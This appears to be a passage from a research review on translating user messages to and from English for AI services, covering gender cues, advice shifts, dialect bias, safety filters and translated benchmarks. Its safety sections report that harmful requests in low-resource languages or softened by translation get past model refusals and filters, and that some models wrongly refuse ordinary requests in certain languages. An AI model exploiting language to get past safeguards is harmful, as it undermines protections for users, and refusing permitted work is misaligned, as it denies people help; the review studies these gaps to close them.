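Later neural systems had a similar side effect. Vanmassenhove's *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2018 system that received a tag for the speaker's gender with each sentence. The tag was meant to correct grammatical endings, and it raised automatic evaluation scores, but it often changed word choice as well.

### Lost endings in hospital notes

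Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025) tested the loss of grammar more directly in *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, using doctors' summaries for 1,679 patients with allergies at a children's hospital in Poland. Most summaries didn't state the child's sex, but the Polish grammar showed it. A boy is *pacjent* and a girl is *pacjentka*, and "was admitted" has a different form for each. In English, both become "the patient was admitted".

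The team asked two small models to identify the person's sex from the Polish summaries and then from English translations. Accuracy fell from 98% to 94% for Llama 3 8B, roughly tripling its errors, and from 95% to 92% for Gemma 7B. A simple program that checked Polish word endings was right more than 98% of the time.

The researchers checked 210 of the translations by hand and judged their quality very high. Such a check can miss the loss of details like the patient's sex, because nothing in the English is wrong. In one case, a model that found no sign of the patient's sex filled in "F" on the grounds that this was the common gender for a 13-year-old.

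Translation also made one task, finding drug names, easier. Drug names are harder to recognise in Polish because their endings change. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemma's score rose from 0.61 in Polish to 0.74 in English, and Llama's from 0.86 to 0.89.

Accuracy in identifying sex falls modestly, probably because a long summary contains other clues, including any "he" or "she" that the translator added. A user's message has fewer clues. If a woman writes only that she fainted this morning, the Polish *zemdlałam* shows that she is a woman, but the English "I fainted" does not.

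### How translators guess gender

Translation into English can also invent a gender. Hungarian uses *ő* for both "he" and "she", so the translator must choose one or use "they". In Vanmassenhove's examples, Google Translate turned *Ő főz* into "She cooks" and *Ő kutat* into "He is researching". Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, found that an early version of ChatGPT did the same with Bengali, Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish. These systems are old, but translating from these languages into English still requires the same choice. A Turkish patient who asks whether to follow a specialist's advice may get a reply about "him", although the message never gave the specialist's gender.

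When translating back from English, models usually choose masculine forms if the text doesn't indicate a person's gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tests sentences with no clue to a person's gender. Among the translations that showed a gender, the language model Llama 2 and TowerBase, a version of it trained further for translation, chose the masculine about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, also trained to follow instructions, used the feminine in about 25% of cases.

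Other recent tests had similar results. In *ConGA* (2026), two translation systems turned ambiguous English into masculine forms far more often than feminine ones. Every system in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) favored masculine job titles when translating from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages that have it. The study attributes part of this tendency to grammar, since languages such as Spanish and French use the masculine by default.

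Most of these tests concern the gender of a third person, often someone with a named job. A pipeline's replies are mainly about "you" and its drafts are about "I", but stereotypes appear in these translations too. In Vanmassenhove's examples, "you are beautiful" became the feminine *tu es belle* in French, while "you are smart" became the masculine *tu es intelligent*. A reply could therefore address the same user as a woman in one sentence and as a man in the next.

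A less masculine default would make the errors fairer without reducing them. Let p be the share of women among a service's users, and f the share of feminine forms that the translator chooses when it has no cue. The chance of a wrong gender is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose translation removes the cue to a user's gender, and the service uses feminine wording for a fraction f of users, regardless of their gender. If half the users are women, the service gets the gender wrong 50% of the time overall, whatever f is. With f = 0.15, it is wrong for 85% of women and 15% of men, and with f = 0.25, for 75% and 25%. To make fewer errors overall, the service must pass on the lost cue, ask the user or avoid gendered wording.

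### The same dilemma in another language

The language of a question can change the advice a model gives, even when the question contains no cue to who is writing. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. In one, the writer wants to know how to tell a teammate to stop replying to emails not addressed to him. They translated the questions into 12 other languages, including Korean, Arabic, German and Spanish, and gave them to eight models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 series.

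For each question, the model chose one of three actions: confrontation (raising the matter directly with the other person or someone in authority), redirection (taking a less direct route, such as mediation or compromise), or disengagement (pausing or reducing contact). The instruction that set out these choices was always in English.

| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
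|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In the other language, answering in it | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Original English, told to answer as a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language, answering in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Translated into the other language and back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |

Working in the other language lowered confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, while telling the model in English that it was a native speaker lowered it by only 1.8 points. Won and Hu tried two other wordings of that instruction on a smaller set of questions, and both also led to more confrontation than working in the other language.

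The last two rows help show what caused the shift. When the model read the question in the other language but answered in English, about three-quarters of the shift remained. When the team translated the question back into English first, the shift disappeared. This last setup is the closest to a translate-first pipeline, and in it the model gave roughly the advice an English speaker would get.

The size of the effect varied widely by language and model. For Japanese, Korean and Chinese, confrontation was 33.0% when questions were translated back into English and 23.0% when the models worked in those languages. For German, Dutch and Swedish, it was 37.2% and 34.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, from 38.4% to 19.3%, while the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model hardly changed. Excluding Claude reduces the average difference from 6.6 percentage points to 4.8.

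However, this study did not directly test translated user messages. It took its dilemmas from an English forum, and a translation program chose the wording in each language, including any gender or level of politeness. The shift therefore reflects the models' response to a language rather than to anything a particular speaker revealed. Questions that people write in Korean themselves might produce a shift of a different size or kind.

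The study also can't show which advice was better, because Won and Hu did not ask speakers of these languages what they would recommend. GPT-4o rated each open-ended answer for practical help, such as planning what to do or thinking through the consequences. Compared with answers to the original English, the combined rating was 0.09 standardised units lower for questions translated back into English, 0.54 lower for answers in the other language and 0.98 lower for the native-speaker persona. The models had to translate their answers into English before GPT-4o rated them, which may explain part of the 0.54. Of these three sets, the answers to questions translated back into English are most like a pipeline's, and GPT-4o rated them highest for practical help.

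The persona answers used more warm and friendly words than answers written in the other language, but GPT-4o rated them lower for attention to people's feelings and for concrete detail. A developer who reads a few of them might like their tone and miss these weaknesses.

### When a cue helps and when it harms

Some cues about the speaker should affect the answer. A doctor who hears that a young woman has fainted may ask whether she could be pregnant, and the Polish verb shows that the speaker is a woman while the English one doesn't. Tworek and colleagues give allergies as another example, since some are more common in boys. When someone asks for help with a letter to a superior, their own level of deference suggests how formal the letter should be. A model can ask for missing facts only if it detects that something is missing.

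The case against keeping cues is that models may treat people worse because of them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, which concerns African American English. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a text named their race, but produced negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. The gap was wider in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training may have reduced negative statements about race without changing the models' responses to the dialect.

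Later studies extend the finding to other varieties. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with the same sentences in standard German. Every model associated the dialect speakers with more negative traits, and the bias also appeared in decisions about them. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports bias linked to both race and prestige in judgments about housing across American and Nigerian varieties of English.

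The models in these experiments judge people, which a farm-advice service doesn't need them to do, so it has much less reason to worry about the results than a service that screens tenants or job applicants. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) cautions that its tests measure stereotypes, and that the effect of those stereotypes on final decisions needs further study.

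For ordinary requests, the closest evidence is about phrasing. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways, once with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and once without them. Four models generally wrote plainer and less formal documents when the request had these features. Adding a man's or woman's name to the request made no consistent difference.

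However, the rewriting may have changed what the user seemed to want. One request became "Let's compose an email together", and the model replied with an offer to help and a first draft instead of a finished email, which is a reasonable response to an invitation to collaborate. Plainer language also isn't always worse. The study is stronger evidence that wording affects the result than that models treat women unfairly. A translator that removed "maybe" from a message could change the answer for the same reason.

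Grammatical gender may matter less. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models responded when a student or professor asked for reading material about a false statement. The Hindi requests came in masculine and feminine versions, as did the professor's requests in German. The writer's gender had little or no effect on how the models corrected the error. The requests had nothing to do with gender, though, so this doesn't show what would happen with health or relationship advice.

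The language itself made more difference. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi. When models challenged a false statement in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of their replies did so indirectly. In a survey of 300 people who read replies in English, German or Chinese, indirect or mixed corrections sometimes left readers believing the false statement. Having the model answer in English might therefore make the correction clearer, as long as the translation back doesn't soften it.

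Translation removes most signs of dialect, so it may protect some users from prejudice. The system in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) removes dialect deliberately. One model rewrites questions from other English dialects into Standard American English, and a second model answers them. The first model then checks the answer and may catch meaning lost in the rewriting. Translate-first pipelines usually lack this check.

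### Carrying the cues across

A service can give each cue only to the components that need it. In the Russian example, the return translator needs the writer's gender, but the answering model can suggest a good apology without it. The service could extract "writer: feminine, boss: feminine, address: polite" from the original and pass this note directly to the return translator. The Russian would then be correct, and the note could not affect the advice. For a health question, though, the answering model may need the patient's sex.

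Translation systems don't always follow such notes. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) finds that systems often kept the masculine form for stereotypically male jobs even when the English sentence contained "she". TowerInstruct used pronoun clues better than the two models without instruction training, so newer systems may do better still. Ghosh and Caliskan found that ChatGPT used the right Bengali job titles when the English gave a person's gender. But it tended to refer to men more respectfully than to women in the same job, so the translator may need a note about respect as well as one about gender.

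Notes to the answering model are riskier. In Won and Hu's study, saying that the user was a native speaker of a language did not reproduce the effect of the language itself, and it made the advice less practical. Bui and colleagues found that calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than the dialect itself did. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite with race labels, so a developer can't assume that an explicit label is safer or more harmful than the cue it replaces. The safest note probably gives only what the answer needs, such as "the patient is a woman", and leaves out region, dialect and native language.

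Sending the original message alongside the English avoids deciding in advance which cues matter. Won and Hu's results indirectly support this method, since most of the shift in advice remained when a model read the other language and answered in English. But those models saw no English version, and a model given both might rely mainly on the English. The method also passes on everything in the original, including dialect.

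The translator that turns the English answer back into the user's language also needs the user's original message. Even if the answering model interprets *uspela* correctly, the apology it writes in English can't show that the speaker is a woman, so the translator has to guess. A language model used as the translator could copy the feminine ending and the polite address from her message. Including the message only makes the prompt longer, and a developer can test whether it works by sending the same request in masculine and feminine versions and checking the endings in the results.

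The gendered forms in a Russian message don't always match the user's gender. A son may write to a clinic in his mother's voice, and a message may quote someone else's words. Some users also want neither masculine nor feminine forms. A translator can often avoid the choice with a sentence like *mne ne udalos' zakonchit' otchyot* ("I didn't manage to finish the report"), which fits a writer of any gender. In a long reply, though, avoiding every gendered form can make the Russian stiff.

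Asking the user is more reliable than guessing. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of friendly and direct chatbots, found no significant difference between men and women in how the two styles affected success or satisfaction. It recommends letting users control the style instead of inferring it from their gender. A service could ask once how users want to be addressed and save the answer for the return translator. It would still need to check each message for the gender of other people the user writes about, such as a boss or patient.

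## Whether safety checks written for English work on translated messages

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and many add a content filter, a separate program that checks each message and blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. Either safeguard can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one. When messages are translated first, both safeguards usually receive the English version instead of the user's own words, so they can miss a threat if the translator leaves it out.

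### Why developers check the English version

Many models refuse harmful requests most reliably in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four small open models on 100 such requests in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused every request in English, but in Somali Llama refused 7% and Gemma 60%. These models are old, and a model that barely knows Somali may fail to refuse but still give no usable help. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise with human annotators, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that depended on the type of harm.

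A safety filter can catch an unsafe request in English but miss the same request in Chinese, as an example in *MrGuard* (2025) shows. If every message is translated into English before it reaches the filter, a developer has to build and test only one filter. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that works this way, but reports that it depends on the translator and handles slang and idioms poorly.

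English is the safest language for some models but not for others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo complied with none of a set of harmful requests in English, but with 13.7% after they were translated into other languages. Llama, however, failed most often in English.

### How translation can hide or invent a threat

Some languages have everyday expressions for suicide that sound mild in English. A Chinese speaker may say that a friend is *xiǎng bu kāi*, literally "unable to think it through", and mean that the friend may be suicidal. A translator could reasonably write "taking things hard", and a filter designed to detect people in crisis would not flag the message. Translation can also cause false alarms. A grandmother might use the Lebanese endearment *to'oborni*, literally "may you bury me", to a child she hopes will outlive her, and a word-for-word translation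 could set off a self-harm alert.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open filter for 46 languages, reports that the models used to translate its English training examples turned slang and terse requests into clean, formal prose. Some softened harmful requests, so the developers added a second model to reject translations that had lost the original intent. For Amharic, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate.

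The translation models also refused to translate some harmful texts, typically 5% to 20% depending on the language. A check for English refusal phrases missed one refusal in Swahili, and the system stored it as a harmless message. If this happened in a live service, the filter would check the translator's polite refusal instead of the user's message and pass it as harmless.

### Separating poor translation from weak safeguards

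When a model answers a harmful request that has been translated into Bengali, its safeguards may be weak in Bengali, or the translation may no longer ask for anything harmful. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026). They used 315 English requests and their translations into nine languages: Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

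The team then estimated the chance of a safe response by adding language terms to the kind of ability-and-difficulty formula used in *The Masked Advantage*:

P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub>[(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)]).

Here i is the request, j the model configuration and L the language, with σ as before.

- θ is the configuration's general safety, and δ is how much that changes in a given language.
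- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language across all requests.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

Weak safeguards in a language affect many requests, so they appear mainly in δ and γ, while a mistranslation distorts the result for one request in one language and appears in τ. To separate these terms, the team used as fixed points 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language, and chose a method that keeps τ near zero unless there is clear evidence against it.

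Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages from 1 to 5. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, about 11% in total. Average τ was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. If a configuration handles a request of average α safely 94% of the time in English, and only τ differs between the languages, it would handle a poor translation safely about 76% of the time and a good one about 92% of the time.

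Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, partly because few of the translations were bad. Among the 50 most extreme values of τ, the team found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine, and a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, so models that answered them were not necessarily less careful in Bengali.

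An accurate translation can also change how threatening a request sounds. The native speakers reviewed 30 requests with perfect translation scores and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the wording sounded different, for example less threatening or less specific. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking translation quality would not catch every softened message.

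English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, and correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point. For models that are least safe in English, translating a user's message into English may make a refusal less likely.

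The study's translations go from English into other languages, and the models were never given versions translated back into English, so it does not test a translate-first pipeline. It also counts every refusal as safe, although GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. Refusing those requests unnecessarily would therefore make a model look safer.

### Filters on the original and on its translation

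*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, is the broadest direct comparison. It tested filters for toxic language on human-written, human-labeled comments in 17 languages. It measured AUC, the chance that a filter scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%.

In one study, translating messages into English and filtering the translations worked better than the best ready-made filter for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. Compared with filters trained on the same kind of data as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. The first result may overstate the benefit of translation, because the researchers picked the best pairing of translator and filter after seeing the scores, and they had more options to choose from with translation than without it. But when they used the same multilingual filter on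 the original and translated messages, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems than in low-resource ones. This may be because the multilingual filter was weak in every language, so the benefit depended on translation quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, however, translation helped in six of the seven low-resource languages. As with HaloGuard, some translation models refused to translate toxic text, and extra training in translation reduced refusals in every language.

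Other studies are less favourable. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translation removed context that models needed to recognise hateful memes, and called it an unreliable basis for moderation worldwide. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested a filter meant to block requests for personal information held in a company's documents. The table shows the share of these requests that the filter blocked.

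| Language of the request | Filter reads the original | Filter reads an English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| German | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Arabic | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Swahili | 76.7% | 71.3% |

The filter blocked every harmful request written in English. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did both the translating and the filtering. The same model had also translated the original English requests into the other languages, often keeping only a fragment, so translating them back could not restore what was missing. A better translator might reverse the result. Li and colleagues did not test the filter on harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% in every row of their results.

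### False alarms and missed harms by language

Neither the Meta study nor the privacy study shows how translation changes both error rates. Tests of filters that read the original messages show how uneven those rates can already be. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used hate-speech tests that native speakers wrote or checked in 11 languages. The harmless cases resemble hateful ones, for example by quoting an insult to object to it, and the hateful cases contain no slurs or swear words.

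| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi because they flag less of everything in Hindi, including hate. *SingGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern in several other filters. PolyGuard raises more false alarms in Arabic than in English, and it also misses more hate.

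The filters were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The harmless test cases are also unusually difficult, so ordinary messages should cause far fewer false alarms. The researchers declare that they work for or advise a company that develops competing systems. Translation might help a good deal in Arabic, but it is less promising for Hindi in Latin letters, which Google Translate handled badly in the PaLM 2 tests.

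Some of the differences between languages are due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. Chance could therefore explain the two filters' differences in false alarms, but the differences in missed hate are too large.

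Models' own refusals can also vary by language. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 2.0% of ordinary medical questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found many more wrongful refusals in Spanish when users asked models to remove hate from a text, and suggested informal language and idioms as the cause.

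Larger models' judgments of an AI agent's next action also seem to vary less with the language of the user's request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) changed only that language. Small filters tended to miss more attacks and mid-sized ones tended to block more harmless actions, while the leading models' error rates changed by about one percentage point at most. Stable error rates don't always mean that a model understood the request well, since Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when it saw no request at all.

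### One threshold for two groups of users

A filter usually gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold. One toxicity filter that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless French cases a typical score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese ones 0.83, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass a typical harmless case in French but flag one in Portuguese.

The smaller version of HaloGuard flagged 22.1% of harmless English messages and missed 0.3% of harmful ones. For Indic languages, it flagged 68.5% of harmless messages and missed 5.8% of harmful ones. The Indic figures probably describe Hindi alone, because the table's overall averages fit a 17-language test in which Hindi is the only Indic language.

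| | English speakers | Indic-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged, of 9,900 | about 2,190 | about 6,780 |
| Harmful messages missed, of 100 | fewer than 1 | about 6 |

The totals are higher than a service would see, because safety tests contain many borderline requests. This filter flagged only 4.3% of harmless messages on other English tests. The comparison between the groups is more informative. A harmless message from an Indic-language speaker is three times as likely to be flagged, and a harmful one is also more likely to get through. Raising the threshold for that group would flag fewer harmless messages but let more harmful ones through.

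Translation could improve both rates. Let f be the filter's false-alarm rate in English and n its rate of missed harm, and assume that both also hold for translated text. If translation makes a share s of harmful messages look harmless, the filter misses

(1 − s)·n + s·(1 − f)

of them. With f = 0.221 and n = 0.003, this stays below 5.8% as long as s is under about 7%. By the same reasoning, translation would have to make about 60% of harmless messages look harmful before it caused more false alarms than reading the original does.

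The result is the opposite for European languages. HaloGuard flagged 16.2% of harmless messages in its group of mostly European languages, fewer than in English, and missed 1.0% of harmful ones. Even a perfect translation into English would raise false alarms to 22.1%, and if translation softened just 1% of harmful messages, HaloGuard would also miss more of them.

### Checking both versions

A service can run its filter on both the original message and the translation, then compare the results. *CultureGuard* (2025) uses a related check when building training data, translating each text back into English and keeping it only if the safety label is unchanged. A live service can't discard a user's message, so it needs a rule for what to do when the two results differ.

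Blocking a message when either version is flagged catches the most harm, but it also blocks every harmless message that either check wrongly flags. In the HaloGuard example, at least 68.5% of harmless Indic-language messages would be blocked, however good the translation. Blocking only when both versions are flagged would bring that down to 22.1% or less, but it would miss at least 5.8% of harmful messages. If a person reviewed every message on which the two results differed, they would have to read at least 4,600 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Checking both versions is practical only where the filter already works fairly well on the original, because disagreements are then rarer and more likely to point to a translation error.

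A translate-first pipeline already has both the original message and its English translation, so checking both takes only one more run of a filter that may be quite small. A service that uses direct inference would have to add a translator. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), translating a test item into Thai took a median of 3.4 seconds with GPT-5.1 and 10.9 seconds with GPT-5-mini. Chat messages are often shorter, and the filter can check the original while the translator works. The model's reply needs similar checks, because a filter run only on the English answer does not check the version the user will read.

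Training a filter on more languages avoids the need to translate messages before checking them. *PolyGuard* (2025) was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, but its Arabic results show that including a language in the training data does not ensure good results. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports more even scores on users' messages, with 0.891 in English and an average of 0.879 in ten Indic languages, where 1 is perfect. For languages that no filter handles well, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language. Those reviewers need the original message because a softened English version could mislead them as it misled the filter.

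## Whether tests translated from English overstate the benefit of translating

Most of the accuracy figures that favour translating come from tests originally written in English. Translating a Swahili item from such a test back into English gives something close to the original, which is the version the model answers best. A Swahili speaker's own question has no English original to recover, so these tests may overstate how much translation helps real users.

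A single mistranslated word in a test could make translating into English look more helpful than it is. Suppose an English question about morality contains the word "wrong", and the test's French version has *faux*, which means factually false. A model that reads the French gets a confusing question. But a translator may well turn *faux* back into "wrong", which repairs the question by accident. Translating then appears to improve accuracy, although a French speaker asking about morality would not have written *faux*. The model may also have seen the English original during training, and a translation that closely matches it could help the model recall the answer.

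English origins can make direct inference easier too, so both effects matter. Let T be a model's accuracy with translation and D its accuracy without. A test overstates the benefit of translating by

(T<sub>test</sub> − T<sub>real</sub>) − (D<sub>test</sub> − D<sub>real</sub>).

Suppose a model scores 80% with translation and 70% without it on a test, but 75% and 68% on real messages. The test shows a gain of 10 points when the real gain is 7. If the score without translation fell by more than the score with translation, the test would understate the gain instead.

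The question applies to Global-MMLU and MMLU-ProX, which Wu and colleagues used, to PolyMath, the mathematics collection Kang and colleagues used, and to XCOPA, whose items in other languages were all translated from an English test. The translations vary in quality. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports that Google Translate translated Global-MMLU and that people corrected only about 20% of the text. *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) reports that several language models wrote the first translations for MMLU-ProX and that experts reviewed them.

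### When two sentences lose their shared words

The concern that translation distorts these comparisons goes back to Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre's *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020). They studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their main test was XNLI, for which professional translators translated English sentence pairs into 14 languages, working on each sentence separately.

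Models trained on pairs of English sentences learn that two sentences probably agree if they share many words. Suppose the first sentence is "The child fell asleep on the train" and the second is "The child was on a train". Spanish translators working separately might write *niño* in one and *crío* in the other. Translating these back into English could give "child" and "kid", leaving the pair with fewer shared words but the same meaning.

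The models' errors fitted this explanation. A third of the pairs belonged in each category, but an English model labelled 40.7% of the machine-translated pairs "neither", compared with 32.8% of the English originals.

Artetxe and colleagues then changed the training data to resemble the test. They machine-translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, again one sentence at a time, so that the model would rely less on words shared by the two sentences in a pair. This and an adjustment to how often the model chose each answer raised its accuracy on translated test items from 77.8% to 82.1%. Similar changes raised the best direct result, which came from a multilingual model, from 80.1% to 82.9%.

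The correction therefore reduced translation's disadvantage from 2.3 points to 0.8. The paper concludes that earlier work had underestimated translation into English, contrary to the suspicion that restoring the English originals inflates its benefit. A test item translated from English and back has been translated twice, and each translation can remove shared words.

The effect was much smaller in question answering, where the test's translators had seen the question and its answer together. Current chat models also don't depend on training for this one task, so the 4.3 points should not be added to their scores. But translators still sometimes translate related pieces of text separately. Yukhymenko and colleagues say that translating Global-MMLU's questions and answer options separately caused grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian.

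### The same comparison with sentences written in Spanish

Artetxe and colleagues also built a test that had no English original. They took sentences from five Spanish websites and asked native speakers to write three more for each: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither, making 2,490 pairs. A machine translation system then translated the pairs into English. The table compares this test with XNLI's Spanish items, using results from a multilingual model trained on ordinary English.

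| Origin of the test | Spanish text | Machine-translated into English | Cost of translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English, then translated into Spanish | 85.5% | 84.2% | 1.3 points |
| Written in Spanish | 81.0% | 78.5% | 2.5 points |

Translating lowered the score by 1.2 points more when the sentences were originally written in Spanish. The paper does not make this comparison, but its scores differ in the same direction for all four other versions of the training data, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. This is the most direct support for the suspicion, because both tests used the same model with and without translation.

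The evidence is still modest, because the two tests had different content and different systems translated them into English. Spanish is also among the easiest languages to translate, so the difference might be much larger in Yoruba.

Human translators also translated the test written in Spanish into English. The model scored 77.5% on their version, one point lower than on the machine translation, so a translation that is better for human readers isn't necessarily easier for a model.

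### Translated tests can also flatter direct inference

A language model's translation into Tamil may follow the English closely, and a model trained mostly on English may handle that Tamil better than a Tamil speaker's own writing. D would then be too high on the test, and translation would appear to have less room to help.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found strong evidence that models' scores depend on whether a person or a language model translated the test. They gave 25 models that choose among listed options the same items in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The models did better on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of these differences were statistically significant.

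| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeleBele, questions on a passage | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI, comparing two sentences | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

On BeleBele, the models score 4.7 points lower than in English when the test is translated by humans, but only 1.1 points lower when it is translated by a language model. In Tamil, the gap is 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. A developer who used only language-model translations would conclude that the models read Tamil much better than they do, and might decide that users' messages didn't need translating.

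Du and colleagues did not translate the items back into English, so their results show what happens to D but not to T. They also compared two kinds of translation with each other, rather than comparing translations with native writing.

Hebrew shows why native writing could be harder still. According to *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), translated Hebrew may keep English word order and use separate words for relationships that Hebrew usually marks within words. For "the teacher's house", a translator might write *ha-bayit shel ha-more*, where *shel* means "of", while a Hebrew writer could use the compact *beit ha-more*. In tests full of the first form, a model rarely encounters the second. Compact wording could also make translation into English harder, so it might lower both T and D.

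Machine translation does not always make a test easier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model scored 95.6% on 250 school mathematics problems that people had translated into Greek, and 90.7% on machine-translated problems from the same collection. Three versions of the model with extra Greek training scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations. Models from the same commercial family wrote both the training examples for these versions and the test translations, so the machine-translated test favoured a style the versions had been trained on. A pipeline might get a similar advantage if its translator came from the same family as the system that translated the test.

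Poor translations also lower direct scores simply because the questions no longer make sense. In a case study of Icelandic tests, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), annotators checked items from a machine-translated test and marked none as valid. When Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four tests into Eastern and Southern European languages, models' scores rose by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU, the English exam test behind Global-MMLU, and by 3.4 points on Winogrande, a test of who or what a sentence refers to. A pipeline that translates a broken item back into English keeps most of its errors, so an experiment that supplies the English original, which has none of them, exaggerates what a real translator could do.

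### From Chinese back into English

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure how much translated Chinese tests misstate a model's ability. They begin with a difference that nobody can observe directly:

score on the translated test − score on a natural Chinese version of the same items = TT + E.

TT, the "translation tax", is how much the score rises because traces of English, such as familiar phrasing, help the model. E is the effect of errors in meaning, which usually lower the score. Both effects could be large and still nearly cancel out, leaving little overall distortion in the score on a translated test.

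Their first method compares original English questions with versions translated into Chinese and back. They sampled 228 questions from MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU, and 100 from BeleBele. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, translated the Chinese questions into English, and three OpenAI models answered both the original and the back-translated questions.

Across the two tests, the models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on the originals (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned blank answers and so left fewer questions to compare, the difference fell to 1.5 points (−0.8 to 3.9). The drop is probably real but small. It could come from missing traces of the original, unnatural English or changed meaning, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

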